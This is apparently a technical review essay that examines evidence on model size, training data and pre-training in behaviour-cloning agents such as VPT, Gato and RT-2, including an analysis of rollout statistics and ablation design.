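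The data source and model size changed along with the amount of data. Policies given up to 1,000 hours trained on contractors' play with real keypresses, and those given 5,000 hours or more trained on web video labelled by the IDM. To save compute, the team used the 71M model for every point except the last, which used the 0.5B model from the main experiments.

The data source changes from contractors to web videos between 1,000 and 5,000 hours, near where crafting tables first appear. The videos had less accurate labels and probably looked less like the test environment, which should have made the larger datasets look worse than they were. But the videos also came from many more players, and the contractors spent some of their hours only chopping wood, both of which could have made the larger datasets look better. This makes the curve hard to interpret around that point, though a fivefold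 increase in data is still a natural explanation for better play.

The last point is a bigger problem, but the size comparison helps because it includes a 71M model also trained on all 70,000 hours. After fine-tuning, that model did worse than the 0.5B one, so some of the fine-tuned policies' jump at the last point comes from the larger model and its extra passes, not from the data. Stone tools appear at the same point, so they may have needed more data, more parameters, more training or some mixture. Unless a 71M model trained on the full dataset also makes stone tools, the experiment can't support the reading, sometimes given, that the skill emerges at a certain amount of data.

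In the zero-shot results, the error is in the opposite direction. The 71M model trained on all the data crafted more than the 0.5B model did, so the last point on the zero-shot curve is lower than it would have been if the team had used the same model size throughout. The benefit of going to 70,000 hours was probably larger than the curve suggests.

Training the 71M and 0.5B models on, say, 5,000 hours and on 70,000, for the same number of passes, would have taken four runs and shown how much model size and data each add. The team already had three of the four, though with different numbers of passes, and lacked only the 0.5B model trained on 5,000 hours. But Baker and colleagues mainly wanted to show that contractors' hours are better spent on training an IDM than on training a policy directly. The curve supports this, since policies trained on 1,000 hours or less of real keypresses did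 far worse than those trained on many thousands of hours of inferred ones.

### What became of the labelling method?

VPT's inverse dynamics model worked only in Minecraft. By 2025 several groups had extended the method to other games and to ordinary computer use, and in 2026 the datasets grew much larger.

| Agent | Data with known actions | Data with extracted actions | Size of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
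| VPT (2022) | 1,962 hours | About 70,000 hours | 0.5 billion |
| D2E (2025) | 259 hours | More than 1,000 hours | 1 billion |
| VideoAgentTrek (2025) | Existing recordings of people using computers | 39,000 tutorial videos | 7 billion |
| NitroGen (2026) | 8 million synthetic frames | 40,000 hours | 500 million |
| FDM-1 (2026) | 40,000 hours | 11 million hours, of which the policy used a portion | Not published |

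In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a single IDM for many games, and it could label games that weren't in its training data. It predicts each event together with its time, so it doesn't have to output "nothing happened" twenty times a second. Training it cost about $800 in computing. Yue and colleagues used their own multi-game IDM to measure how much inferred labels help. They trained one policy on all of their labelled data, one on a tenth of it, and one on that tenth plus videos with inferred labels. They scored the policies by perplexity, a form of prediction loss in which 1 is perfect. The policy trained on the tenth alone reached 1.40 before it started to overfit, and adding the videos brought this down to 1.08. The policy trained on all the real labels was still somewhat better. They judged actual play only by eye, and they warn that perplexity may not match how well a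 policy plays. Yue, Salia and colleagues later released more than 8,300 hours of recorded human play with *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026).

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to office work in *VideoAgentTrek*. Their IDM finds each click, drag or typed phrase in a YouTube tutorial and works out where the user clicked or what they typed. It produced 1.52 million steps. They trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters either on human demonstrations alone or on the tutorials and then the demonstrations. With the tutorials, the success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of real desktop tasks, rose from 9.3% to 15.8%, though part of the gain seems to come from giving the agent more computation at test time. Accuracy on a benchmark that scores single steps rose from 64.1% to 69.3%. Because the model's size stayed the same, these gains are evidence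 about the effect of data that VPT's curve couldn't provide. But the version with tutorials also trained for much longer, on 26 billion extra tokens.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) labels actions without an IDM. It uses videos in which the player shows a live picture of the game controller in a corner of the screen, and a network reads the buttons off that picture with 96% accuracy per frame. The team collected 71,000 hours covering more than 1,000 games, and kept 40,000 hours after discarding stretches in which the player did nothing for more than half the time. Without this filter, the policy was idle too often, as VPT's early clones were.

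To test pre-training in NitroGen, Magne and colleagues left one game out, fine-tuned the policy on it, and compared the result with an identical network trained from scratch. Pre-training raised task completion by an average of 10% for a top-down dungeon game and 25% for a 3D action game. With only 30 hours of data on the 3D game, it helped most in combat (52%) and very little in tasks specific to that game (5%). All these percentages are relative to the network trained from scratch. NitroGen has 500 million parameters, about as many as VPT, and the team didn't publish a comparison with other sizes.

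FDM-1, which operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, has by far the most data. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* reports training an inverse dynamics model (IDM) on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings, then using it to label 11 million hours of video. The ratio is 275 hours of labelled video for every hour the contractors recorded, compared with about 36 for VPT. FDM-1 can also process nearly two hours of video at once, while VPT processed only a few seconds.

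Standard Intelligence trained policies on contractors' labels and on inferred labels, a comparison missing from VPT's data curve, and tested both throughout training. Inferred labels gave better results on tasks that depend on the mouse, such as hitting targets and working through menus. On typing, the policy with inferred labels improved more slowly, which the company attributes to the IDM's errors. The policy with contractors' labels ran out of fresh data early, so the comparison covers only the start of training.

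Standard Intelligence writes that FDM-1 "consistently improves with scale", but its published curves show the effect of longer training, not of more parameters. The company's *A Brief Fundraising Update* argues that FDM-1 has moved computer use from being limited by data to being limited by compute. If so, how the company divides its compute between a larger model and more hours of video now matters a good deal, but it hasn't published a comparison of model sizes that would help others decide.

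## What did RT-2 show about model size and pre-training?

Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 at 5 billion and 55 billion parameters. In conditions new to the robot, the larger model's success rate was 10 percentage points higher with one training method and 19 points higher with another. But pre-training on web data added more than 30 points to the 5B model's success rate, and a 12B version from another model family did as well as the 55B one.

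### How a vision-language model becomes a robot policy

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, one token at a time. To make one control a robot, Brohan and colleagues wrote the robot's actions as text. At each step the arm can move along three axes, rotate about three axes, and open or close its gripper. Like Gato, RT-2 rounds each of these seven quantities to a numbered bin, but with 256 bins instead of Gato's 1,024. An eighth number, placed before the other seven, indicates whether to continue or end the episode.

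*New model translates vision and language into action* (Chebotar and Yu, 2023), Google DeepMind's announcement of RT-2, gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217" as an example of an action. The first number is the flag, the next three are for movement, the next three are for rotation and the last is for the gripper. If the arm could move up to 10 cm in either direction in one step, each bin would be about 0.8 mm wide, which is precise enough to pick up a drinks can.

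Each training input is an image from the robot's camera and a question asking what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, and the answer is the action string. Ordinary language-model training, which raises the probability of the correct next token, then amounts to behaviour cloning. The model needs no new parameters. PaLI-X, one of the two backbones, already has a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E, the other, doesn't, so RT-2 reassigns its 256 rarest tokens to the bins. While controlling the robot, the model can choose only from valid action tokens.

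Fine-tuning on robot data alone could make the model forget what it learned from the web, so RT-2 also tested co-fine-tuning, which mixes the robot data with the original web data. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and about two thirds for PaLM-E.

RT-2's two backbones differ in pre-training as well as size. *PaLI-X* (Chen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) joined a 22-billion-parameter image encoder to a 32-billion-parameter language network and trained the combined model on tasks such as captioning web images, answering questions about them and finding objects in them. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model on both robot planning and web data. On its own, PaLM-E writes a plan in words and relies on separate policies to move the arm. RT-2 uses the 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E.

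### The demonstrations and the 35M baseline

RT-2's robot data came from an earlier project by much the same team. For *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) collected about 130,000 demonstrations, all successful, with 13 robots over 17 months. People steered the robots with virtual-reality controllers, mostly in mock-ups of an office kitchen. The recordings cover 744 instructions, such as "pick iced tea can".

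The policy they trained on this data, RT-1, has 35 million parameters, so the largest RT-2 is about 1,570 times its size. The robot needed three commands a second, which limited how large RT-1 could be. RT-1 also had some pre-training, as its image network had learned to classify ImageNet photographs and another pre-trained network turned the written instructions into numbers.

The RT-1 experiments included tests of size and pre-training on a small scale. Cutting the network by about 40% lowered the success rate on new instructions from 76% to 62%. Starting the image network from random parameters lowered it to 43%. On instructions from the training set, the two changes cost 8 and 13 points. (The size cut is uncertain, because the paper describes it once as 35M to 21M and once as 31M to 25M.)

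Brohan and colleagues also enlarged BC-Z, an older robot policy, to about the size of RT-1. Its success rate rose from 19% to 43% on new instructions, but fell from 72% to 56% on training instructions and from 47% to 23% when extra objects cluttered the scene. Size therefore had no consistent effect on this design.

They also trained a smaller Gato on the same demonstrations, because the original needed 1.9 seconds per command on their robot. With 37 million parameters, it succeeded on 65% of training instructions, compared with 97% for RT-1. The two networks were almost the same size, so the 32-point gap comes from their design. For example, RT-1 combines the instruction with the image early on, while Gato processes each image patch without using the instruction.

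### The size ablation

RT-2 tested its policies on new objects, new backgrounds and new environments, each with an easy and a hard version. The new objects ranged from a banana to a cat toy. The new backgrounds included unfamiliar surfaces, and the hard version added new objects as well. The new environments were a kitchen sink (easy) and an office desk with monitors (hard). The numbers below are success rates in percent, with the easy version first. The rows for RT-1 and the PaLM-E version come from the paper's main comparison, and the other rows come from the ablation.

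| Policy | Training | New objects | New backgrounds | New environments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 35M | Robot data, with a pre-trained image network | 31 / 43 | 71 / 9 | 26 / 14 | 32 |
| PaLI-X, 5B | From scratch | 0 / 10 | 46 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| PaLI-X, 5B | Fine-tuning | 24 / 38 | 79 / 50 | 36 / 23 | 42 |
| PaLI-X, 5B | Co-fine-tuning | 60 / 38 | 67 / 29 | 44 / 24 | 44 |
| PaLI-X, 55B | Fine-tuning | 60 / 62 | 75 / 38 | 57 / 19 | 52 |
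| PaLI-X, 55B | Co-fine-tuning | 70 / 62 | 96 / 48 | 63 / 35 | 63 |
| PaLM-E, 12B | Co-fine-tuning | 84 / 76 | 75 / 71 | 36 / 33 | 62 |

The average weights the six columns of results equally. For the co-fine-tuned 55B model it is 62.3, which the RT-2 paper gives as 63 in one table and 62 in another.

The effect of size depends on the training method. With co-fine-tuning, the 55B model beat the 5B model in all six conditions, by 10 to 29 points. With fine-tuning on robot data alone, it did better in three conditions and worse in the other three. It was 36 points better on easy new objects and 24 points better on hard ones, but 12 points worse on hard backgrounds. Its average gain of 10 points comes from better results with new objects and at the kitchen sink. RT-2 ran each instruction only one to five times, so some of these differences could be chance.

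Pre-training followed by fine-tuning raised the 5B model's success rate from 9% to 42%, a much larger gain than increasing model size gave. Without pre-training, the model had real success only on easy backgrounds, where the robot handled familiar objects such as cola cans and sponges on new surfaces. It got 0% on easy new objects and in both new environments.

That 9% may underestimate what a 5B network can learn from robot data. RT-2 took its learning-rate schedule and similar settings from the original PaLI-X training, and these may not suit a network that starts from random parameters and trains only on data from one kitchen robot. The ablation also didn't test tasks from the training set, so it doesn't show whether the from-scratch model failed to learn from the demonstrations at all or learned them without generalising.

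The team didn't train the 55B model from scratch because the 5B model trained that way performed so poorly. The table can therefore show the effect of size only among pre-trained models. A larger backbone may help because it has more capacity to learn control, or because it learned more from the web before robot training. Training the 55B model from scratch would have helped to separate these explanations.

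The backbones' own test results suggest that the second effect is real. Chen and colleagues compared PaLI-X with its 17B predecessor, PaLI. Accuracy on questions about counting particular objects in a picture, such as giraffes that are drinking, rose from 70.9% to 75.6%, while the score for captioning everyday photos barely changed. PaLI-X also had a broader training mixture than PaLI, so size doesn't account for all of the improvement.

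Co-fine-tuning raised the 55B model's average by about 10 points but the 5B model's by only 2, and it made the 5B model worse on both kinds of new background. Brohan and colleagues conclude that co-fine-tuning helps regardless of size because it keeps the model from forgetting. But Driess and colleagues found that larger language models forget less during fine-tuning, so if forgetting were the whole explanation, the smaller model should probably have gained more. Perhaps the 5B model had less web knowledge to lose, or too little capacity to learn from both web and robot data, though the table isn't enough to tell.

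### What else differed between 5B and 55B?

The team co-fine-tuned the 5B model for 270,000 steps and the 55B model for 80,000, both with a batch size of 2,048 and the same learning rate. The smaller model therefore saw about 553 million examples and the larger one about 164 million. By the approximation C = 6ND, the 55B model still used about 3.3 times as much compute.

This difference could bias the comparison in either direction. The extra steps may have helped the 5B model, in which case a comparison at equal data would show a larger gap, or they may have hurt it through overfitting. Half of its examples were robot data, about 2,100 per demonstration. If the team recorded three steps a second, a demonstration would have to last nearly 12 minutes to supply that many different examples. Picking up a can takes seconds, so the 5B model must have seen the same moments many times. Brohan and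 colleagues don't explain how they chose the number of steps or give the success rate at earlier points in training.

The 5B model also ran faster, issuing about five commands a second compared with one to three for the 55B model, so the larger model reacted more slowly to changes in the camera image. This probably matters little when the objects stand still on a counter, and if it had any effect, it would have worsened the 55B model's results.

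### Was it pre-training that beat RT-1?

In the announcement, Chebotar and Yu presented the rise from RT-1's 32% to RT-2's 62% as a benefit of large-scale pre-training. Both policies learned from the same robot data, but they differ in size and design as well as pre-training, so that comparison alone can't isolate the cause. A run without pre-training is better evidence. In that run, a 5-billion-parameter network scored 9%, far below RT-1, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters.

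The 5B model did worse than RT-1, which is the clearest case in the RT-2 experiments of a larger policy losing to a smaller one. It isn't a clean test of size, because RT-1's image network was pre-trained and the 5B model had no pre-training. That difference probably matters a great deal, since removing the pre-training in the RT-1 ablation lowered the score on new instructions by 33 points.

Not every kind of pre-training helped. RT-2 tested two further baselines that replaced RT-1's image network with a large pre-trained one, either R3M, which had learned from videos of human activities, or VC-1, a visual model designed for robotics. In the new conditions, R3M averaged 12% success and VC-1 averaged 10%, well below the original RT-1. Both also did worse than RT-1 on training tasks. The swap changed how the policy combined images with instructions, which may explain part of the drop.

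A fourth baseline, MOO, used a vision-language model only to mark the right object in the camera image with a coloured pixel, and left control to a policy like RT-1. It scored 58% on easy new objects, compared with 31% for RT-1, but averaged only 35% over all the new conditions. So a vision-language model can help a small policy find an unfamiliar object, but RT-2, which trained the whole model to act, did much better in unfamiliar places.

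### Why did 12B match 55B?

The main comparison included tasks from the training set and a separate test of what the team called emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that the robot data didn't teach. One instruction was to move a banana near the sum of two plus one, with numbers laid out on the table. Others involved pictures, logos, foreign languages and photographs of celebrities. The success rates, in percent, were:

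| Policy | Training tasks | New conditions | New semantic abilities | Arithmetic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 35M | 92 | 32 | 17 | 5 |
| RT-2 with PaLM-E, 12B | 93 | 62 | 40 | 35 |
| RT-2 with PaLI-X, 55B | 91 | 62 | 60 | 25 |

The three policies perform almost equally on training tasks. A network with 35M parameters was enough to learn the movements in these demonstrations, and one with 1,570 times as many parameters did not do measurably better. The smallest Gato model likewise came close to a perfect score on Meta-World's simulated arm tasks. The larger RT-2 models did better only when the robot had to recognise something the demonstrations hadn't covered.

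In the new conditions, the 12B PaLM-E version of RT-2 did as well as the 55B PaLI-X version. If success rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, the two PaLI-X results would put a 12B model at about 51%, but the PaLM-E version scored 62%. Its pre-training may explain some of the difference. Brohan and colleagues note in a footnote that PaLM-E's original training data included robot images, used for planning tasks, that can look like the scenes in these tests. Those images came without low-level actions, but they could still have taught the model to recognise objects from a robot's viewpoint. PaLI-X's pre-training mixture had no robot data.

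The training runs also differed. PaLM-E trained on a larger share of robot data, at a lower learning rate, for a million steps with batches of 512. The result is therefore poor evidence that size stops mattering at 12B. Still, someone choosing a backbone in 2023 couldn't have identified the better one from its parameter count.

Despite their equal averages, the two models also had different strengths. The RT-2 paper describes the PaLM-E version as better in the harder conditions and worse in the easier ones, but this is true only of the background tests. The PaLM-E version did better on both easy and hard new objects, and slightly worse at the office desk, the hard environment. More accurately, it was stronger with unfamiliar objects, which also appear in the hard background tests, while the 55B model was much stronger at the kitchen sink.

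The 55B model scored 20 points higher than the 12B model on the test of semantic abilities. More than three quarters of that gap came from symbols, one of the three categories, in which the robot had to move things to a letter, a number or a picture. The 55B model succeeded in 82% of these attempts and the 12B model in 36%. In the reasoning category they were nearly level, at 46% and 43%.

On arithmetic, however, the PaLM-E version did better than the PaLI-X version, 35% to 25%. The team attributes this to PaLM-E's pre-training, which they say made it better at calculation than the mostly visual PaLI-X. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The test had four instructions with five attempts each, so the difference is seven successes against five. One of the four instructions, moving the banana to the number 2, needs no calculation.

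The team also fine-tuned the PaLM-E version for a few hundred more steps on examples that put a short written plan before the action. The robot could then handle requests that need an intermediate step, such as choosing a rock when someone wants to hammer in a nail. The team showed examples of this at only one model size and didn't measure a success rate.

RT-2 also co-fine-tuned a smaller, 3B vision-language model for Language-Table, a simulated environment where a robot pushes blocks. The model succeeded in 90% of attempts, against 74% for RT-1 and 77% for LAVA, the best earlier policy tested. The reported uncertainty was 10 points for the 3B model and 13 for RT-1. The 3B model also trained on extra tasks, such as predicting the instruction from the images, so pre-training may not explain all of the improvement.

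### What neither size nor pre-training added

RT-2 gained no new physical skills from the web. It could apply a movement it had learned to a new object or a new kind of instruction, but it did badly at movements outside the demonstrations, such as wiping with a towel. It also struggled to fold a towel, to grasp objects by a particular part, such as the handle, and to follow instructions that needed several steps of reasoning. Brohan and colleagues think the robot data didn't contain enough different skills, and suggest that videos of people might supply more.

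Unfamiliar physics also caused failures. In real-world tests of the 3B Language-Table model, the robot went to the correct object but couldn't control it. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana turned because the robot pushed it far from its centre of mass. The model had learned to push blocks, and recognising a banana didn't help it control how the banana moved.

The other limit is speed. The team couldn't run the 55B model on the robot or a desktop machine, so they ran it on a cluster of Google's AI chips in the cloud and sent commands over the network. This avoided the restriction that had kept Gato at 1.18 billion parameters, but the model produced only one to three commands a second, which would be too slow for tasks that need quick corrections. To increase speed, the team suggested compressing such models or training smaller ones to copy them.

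## How much can two or three model sizes prove?

An ablation that trains two or three model sizes once each can show how those sizes rank. The RT-2 ablation, for example, supports the claim that the 55B model did better than the 5B model on one set of tests after one kind of training. Such an ablation can't show the shape of the curve relating size to performance, the best size, or how a model larger than any tested would do.

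VPT's ranking of model sizes reversed after fine-tuning, which shows how hard it is to find the best size from a few models. If performance rises to a single peak and then falls as models grow, the peak is below 248M parameters in the zero-shot results. After fine-tuning it is above 248M, and the results don't set an upper limit.

### Three curves through two points

RT-2's co-fine-tuned models succeeded in 44% of attempts at 5 billion parameters and 63% at 55 billion, an elevenfold increase in size. Two more increases of the same ratio lead to 605 billion and about 6.7 trillion parameters. Any formula with two adjustable constants can pass through two points, so a great many formulas fit RT-2's results perfectly. Here are three, with N in billions of parameters and p as the success rate:

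- A straight line in the logarithm of size: p = 44 + 19·log₁₁(N/5), in percent.
- A logistic curve, which flattens as it nears 100%: ln(p/(1−p)) = −0.24 + 0.77·log₁₁(N/5), with p as a fraction.
- A curve that levels off at 65%: p = 65 − 105/N, in percent.

| Curve | 5B | 12B | 55B | 605B | 6.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 44% | 51% | 63% | 82% | 101% |
| Logistic | 44% | 51% | 63% | 79% | 89% |
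| Levels off at 65% | 44% | 56% | 63% | 65% | 65% |

The straight line must fail at some size, since a success rate can't exceed 100%. But it differs from the logistic curve by only 3 percentage points at 605 billion parameters, so even a model of that size would hardly help to choose between them. The third curve implies that RT-2 had already gained nearly all the benefit of size. Its prediction at 605 billion differs from the other two by 14 to 17 points, yet all three curves fit the published results equally well.

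The slope also depends on the training method. With fine-tuning on robot data alone, RT-2 went from 42% to 52%, so the straight line gives 62% at 605 billion parameters instead of 82%. Extending the co-fine-tuning line down to 35 million parameters, the size of RT-1, gives about 5%, but RT-1 scored 32% on the same tests. RT-1 has a different design, so a slope measured within one family of models may not apply to another.

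With the amount of data held fixed, the scaling formula from the first section reduces to A/N^α plus a constant. Three model sizes will usually determine exactly the three unknowns (A, α and the constant), so testing whether the formula is right requires a fourth size.

### How much of the gap is trial noise?

A robot that succeeds half the time won't succeed in exactly half of any particular set of attempts. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves a result. For the gap between two policies with success rates p₁ and p₂, each tested in n independent rollouts, it is:

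√( p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n )

Brohan and colleagues describe their tests in new conditions as covering more than 280 tasks, with one to five runs of each instruction. Their lists contain only about 130 instructions, so 280 is probably the number of runs. If each model had 280 independent trials, the standard error of the gap between 44% and 63% is about 4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 27 points. The 19-point gap is therefore very unlikely to come from chance variation between trials.

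The trials may not be fully independent. If the gripper can't hold a certain toy, every run with that toy fails, and the repeats add little information. Counting each instruction only once, for 130 trials per model, raises the standard error to 6 points, but the gap between the models is still more than three times that.

Results for individual conditions are much noisier. Splitting 280 trials evenly over six conditions gives about 47 each. At the office desk, the 5B model succeeded in 24% of attempts and the 55B model in 35%. The standard error of that gap is about 9 points, so two equally good models could easily differ by that much.

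For some conditions, an even split overestimates the number of trials. The RT-2 paper lists 21 instructions for hard new objects, and every success rate it reports for any policy on them matches a whole number of successes out of 21. The 5B model's 38% is 8 of 21, and the 55B model's 62% is 13 of 21. Each policy therefore probably tried each instruction once. With 21 trials per policy, the standard error of the difference is 15 points, so even this 24-point gap could be luck.

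Noise also makes the extrapolation uncertain. Even if the straight line were the correct curve, its prediction of 82% at 605 billion parameters would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, giving a 95% interval of 69% to 95%.

None of these figures cover variation between training runs. Retraining the same network with different random starting values and a different order of examples gives a somewhat different policy. If a model's true success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of s points, the standard error of the gap becomes √(4.1² + 2s²). The 19-point gap is then no longer significant at the usual 5% level if s is above about 6 points. RT-2 trained each version only once, so its results can't be used to estimate s.

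Trial noise matters much less for Gato and VPT, which acted in simulation. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, ran Gato 50 times on each task, and averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of the noise. Baker and colleagues averaged their main zero-shot results for VPT over 2,500 hour-long games. Those games give a very precise measurement of one trained network, but another training run might have produced a different result.

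### What did each team hold equal?

| | Gato | VPT | RT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sizes | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Largest relative to smallest, in parameters | 15 times | 7 times | 11 times |
| Held equal | Training tokens | Passes over the data, for the two smaller models only | Robot demonstrations, batch size and learning rate, but not training steps |
| Largest relative to smallest, in training compute | 15 times | 14 times | 3.3 times |
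| Settings that varied with size | Maximum learning rate | Learning rate, batch size and weight decay | Number of training steps |
| Training runs per size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Measure | Return relative to the expert's | Prediction loss; items collected and crafted | Success rate |
| What the tests covered | Training tasks; new object shapes after fine-tuning | New games, possibly with different visuals from the training videos, before and after fine-tuning | New objects, backgrounds and environments, but no training tasks |

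Each team held a different quantity equal across its model sizes. Gato's models all trained on the same number of tokens. By the approximation C = 6ND, the smallest used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations and the largest about 3.7 × 10²¹. To match the largest model's compute, the team would have had to train the smallest for about 15 million steps instead of one million.

Models trained for equal epochs make the same number of passes over their datasets. They also train on the same number of tokens if they share a dataset, as VPT's two smaller models did, but not if their datasets differ in size. Fifteen passes over 5,000 hours of video involve far less training than fifteen passes over 70,000 hours.

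An equal-compute comparison gives the smaller model more training. This is the fairest comparison for someone with a fixed budget and plenty of fresh data. It is less useful when data is limited. VPT's 71M model would have needed about 210 passes over the videos to match the compute of the 0.5B model, and it might have started to memorise them. Robotics teams can't easily collect new demonstrations either.

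RT-2 trained its 5B and 55B models on different numbers of tokens and with different amounts of compute. The 55B model would have had to stop after about 24,500 of its 80,000 steps to match the 5B model's compute.

The right way to compare model sizes depends on which resource is limited. A team with a fixed set of demonstrations should compare sizes at equal data and tune the length of training for each size. A team that pays for computing by the hour should compare them at equal compute. For a robot that has to react quickly, it may be fairer to compare the best policies that can respond in time, regardless of how they were trained.

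Training settings can also favour one size. VPT's three learning rates are all proportional to the square root of the batch size, which suggests that the team applied a rule instead of searching separately for each model. Such rules are reasonable and save a lot of compute, but they may suit one size better than another. RT-2's shared learning rate and batch size carry the same risk.

### How do careful teams compare policies?

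The most thorough example among robot policies is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested whether pre-training on many tasks makes a policy better. They used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations to train a large behaviour model, their term for a policy that learns from demonstrations of many different tasks. They then fine-tuned it on single tasks and compared it with policies trained from scratch on the same tasks. All the policies in their main comparisons had the same architecture, so the study provides no evidence about size, but its testing methods would work equally well for a size ablation.

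The real-world tests used two robot arms at a table. For each starting arrangement of objects, the team ran every policy once, in random order, so any change in the lighting or hardware affected all the policies about equally. The operator didn't know which policy was in control, and rebuilt the arrangement before each run by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. A separate group checked about 27% of the real-world runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those.

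RT-2 also describes running policies one after another in identical conditions, but only for the test of semantic abilities. The 55B model's results are identical in the main comparison and the size ablation, so they probably come from a single set of trials. If the team tested the 5B models on other days, differences between the days could have widened or narrowed the gap between the sizes.

Barreiros and colleagues ran 50 rollouts per task for each policy and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation, for a total of 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. On the study's project page, they say that even with 50 rollouts the 95% confidence interval is 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

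To compare success rates, they used a sequential version of Barnard's exact test, a method for yes-or-no outcomes in small samples. It checks the results pair by pair and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The chance of declaring a difference between two equally good policies stays below 5%, whereas it would be higher if someone ran an ordinary test after every rollout and stopped at the first significant result.

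Each extra pair of policies compared also adds another chance of a false alarm. The team corrected for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, which is called the Bonferroni correction. RT-2's ablation has five policies and therefore ten pairs, which lowers the threshold to 0.5%. A gap then has to exceed about 2.8 standard errors. Assuming 280 trials, RT-2's 19-point gap with co-fine-tuning is 4.6 standard errors and passes, but the 10-point gap with fine-tuning on robot data alone is 2.4 and fails.

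The Toyota results show how easily tests can miss real differences between policies. Averaged over tasks, the pre-trained and fine-tuned policies did better than those trained from scratch, both in simulation and on the real robots. But on 16 simulated tasks from the pre-training data, with about 200 rollouts each, the advantage was statistically clear on only three. When the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, it was clear on ten.

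Pre-training also reduced the amount of new data a task needed. When a real robot had to set a breakfast table, a pre-trained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations did better than a policy trained from scratch on all of them. The team also pre-trained policies on four amounts of data and tested them on five difficult simulated tasks. More data generally led to better results, with no sudden jumps. Few of these rollouts fully succeeded, so the team measured the share of each task's steps that the robot completed.

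Two of their problems are relevant to size comparisons. The first was time limits. The simulator stopped each attempt after a fixed time, while on the real robots a person decided when to stop. When the robot had to turn a mug the right way up, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 88% of real attempts, but this fell to 50% when the team applied the simulator's time limit to the same recordings. Success rates depend heavily on the rules of the test, and so do the gaps between them. If RT-2's tests had been much easier, both models would have scored close to 100% and the 19-point gap between them would have shrunk.

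The other problem was a mistake in the code that rescaled the training data, which the team found only after the tests. Repeating the real-world trials would have cost too much, so they retrained the model and tested it in simulation. Under changed conditions, the corrected model did better than the faulty one on 4 of the 16 tasks. Barreiros and colleagues conclude that choices such as how to rescale the data often matter more than changes to the network or the training algorithm. If the two models in a size ablation differ in more than size, those other differences could affect the result in the same way.

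The team didn't measure variation between training runs, which they say would have been very expensive. Their intervals, like the RT-2 calculations above, therefore describe only the particular networks that were trained. In April 2026 they released the data behind their comparisons as *Data from* (2026), which includes the outcome of nearly every rollout, so other researchers can repeat the analysis or try a different test.

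The number of rollouts needed to compare two models rises steeply as the gap between their success rates shrinks. The table below uses the standard sample-size formula for two success rates on either side of 50%, assuming independent trials, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True gap | Rollouts needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 30 points | about 40 |
| 20 points | about 95 |
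| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |

A team that expects a 10-point gain from a larger model therefore needs more rollouts than RT-2 probably ran for each model, and nearly eight times as many as the Toyota team ran on each real task.

### Do three agents make up for small ablations?

The three teams have a reasonable defence, because their results agree across a multi-task agent, a Minecraft player and a kitchen robot. A second or third training run in one system would show whether its result was a fluke, but would cover a much narrower range of conditions. If size made no difference, Gato's three sizes would come out in the expected order by chance one time in six, as would VPT's after fine-tuning, and RT-2's two sizes would do so half the time. All three orderings would occur together about once in 72 tries.

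The 1-in-72 figure leaves out VPT's zero-shot test, however, in which the smaller models did better. Of the six size comparisons, two for each agent, five favoured the larger models. One of those five, RT-2 with fine-tuning on robot data alone, is weak by the calculation above. Researchers who cite VPT as confirming that bigger is better are relying on its results after fine-tuning.

The other part of the defence is that these experiments take a lot of compute and labour. VPT's largest model took about 155,000 GPU-hours to train. RT-2's evaluation took about 6,000 trials on physical robots, with people resetting the scenes. Few teams have the resources to repeat all of that five times.

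Some repeats would have needed fairly few extra resources, though. Training VPT's two smaller models a second time would have taken about a third of the compute used for the largest. Fine-tuning on house-building took 16 GPUs about 6 hours, less than a thousandth of the GPU-hours for pre-training. Several fine-tuning runs per size would have shown whether the reversal in VPT's ranking was stable, at least for that stage of training. For RT-2, 280 more trials would have increased the total by 5%. The backbone was probably the obstacle to a third size, because each new size needs its own pre-training on web data.

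The three projects are independent in some ways, since they share no authors and trained their agents on different data. Random errors, such as an unlucky training run, should therefore differ between projects. The projects' agreement is good evidence that such errors don't explain the results.

But the projects are also alike in many ways. All three use transformers, turn actions into discrete choices and learn them with the same kind of loss. Gato and RT-2 come from companies with the same owner. Reed and colleagues say large language models inspired their approach, and the other two teams also set out to bring large-scale pre-training to agents, so all three had reason to expect from the start that size would help. The projects are also famous because they worked. A project in which a larger policy did no better would have attracted less attention, so the best-known examples may make size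 look more helpful than it is.

All three comparisons also gave the largest model more compute, which may account for part of the gain in each. A fourth comparison designed the same way would have the same flaw.

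## What do studies with many model sizes find?

Four studies from 2023 to 2026 each compared at least four sizes of agents that copy recorded behaviour. Three conclude that a larger budget should go towards both a bigger model and more data, though they split it differently. The fourth used a limited collection of human play and found that extra parameters helped mainly once data was plentiful.

### How to find the best size for a budget

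Pearce and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, used recordings of Bleeding Edge, an online game in which two teams of four fight each other. Its developer, Ninja Theory, supplied 8.6 years (about 75,000 hours) of play on seven maps, slightly more than VPT's web videos. The recordings include the players' real controller inputs. The policies received ten images a second and chose each action based on the last second of play.

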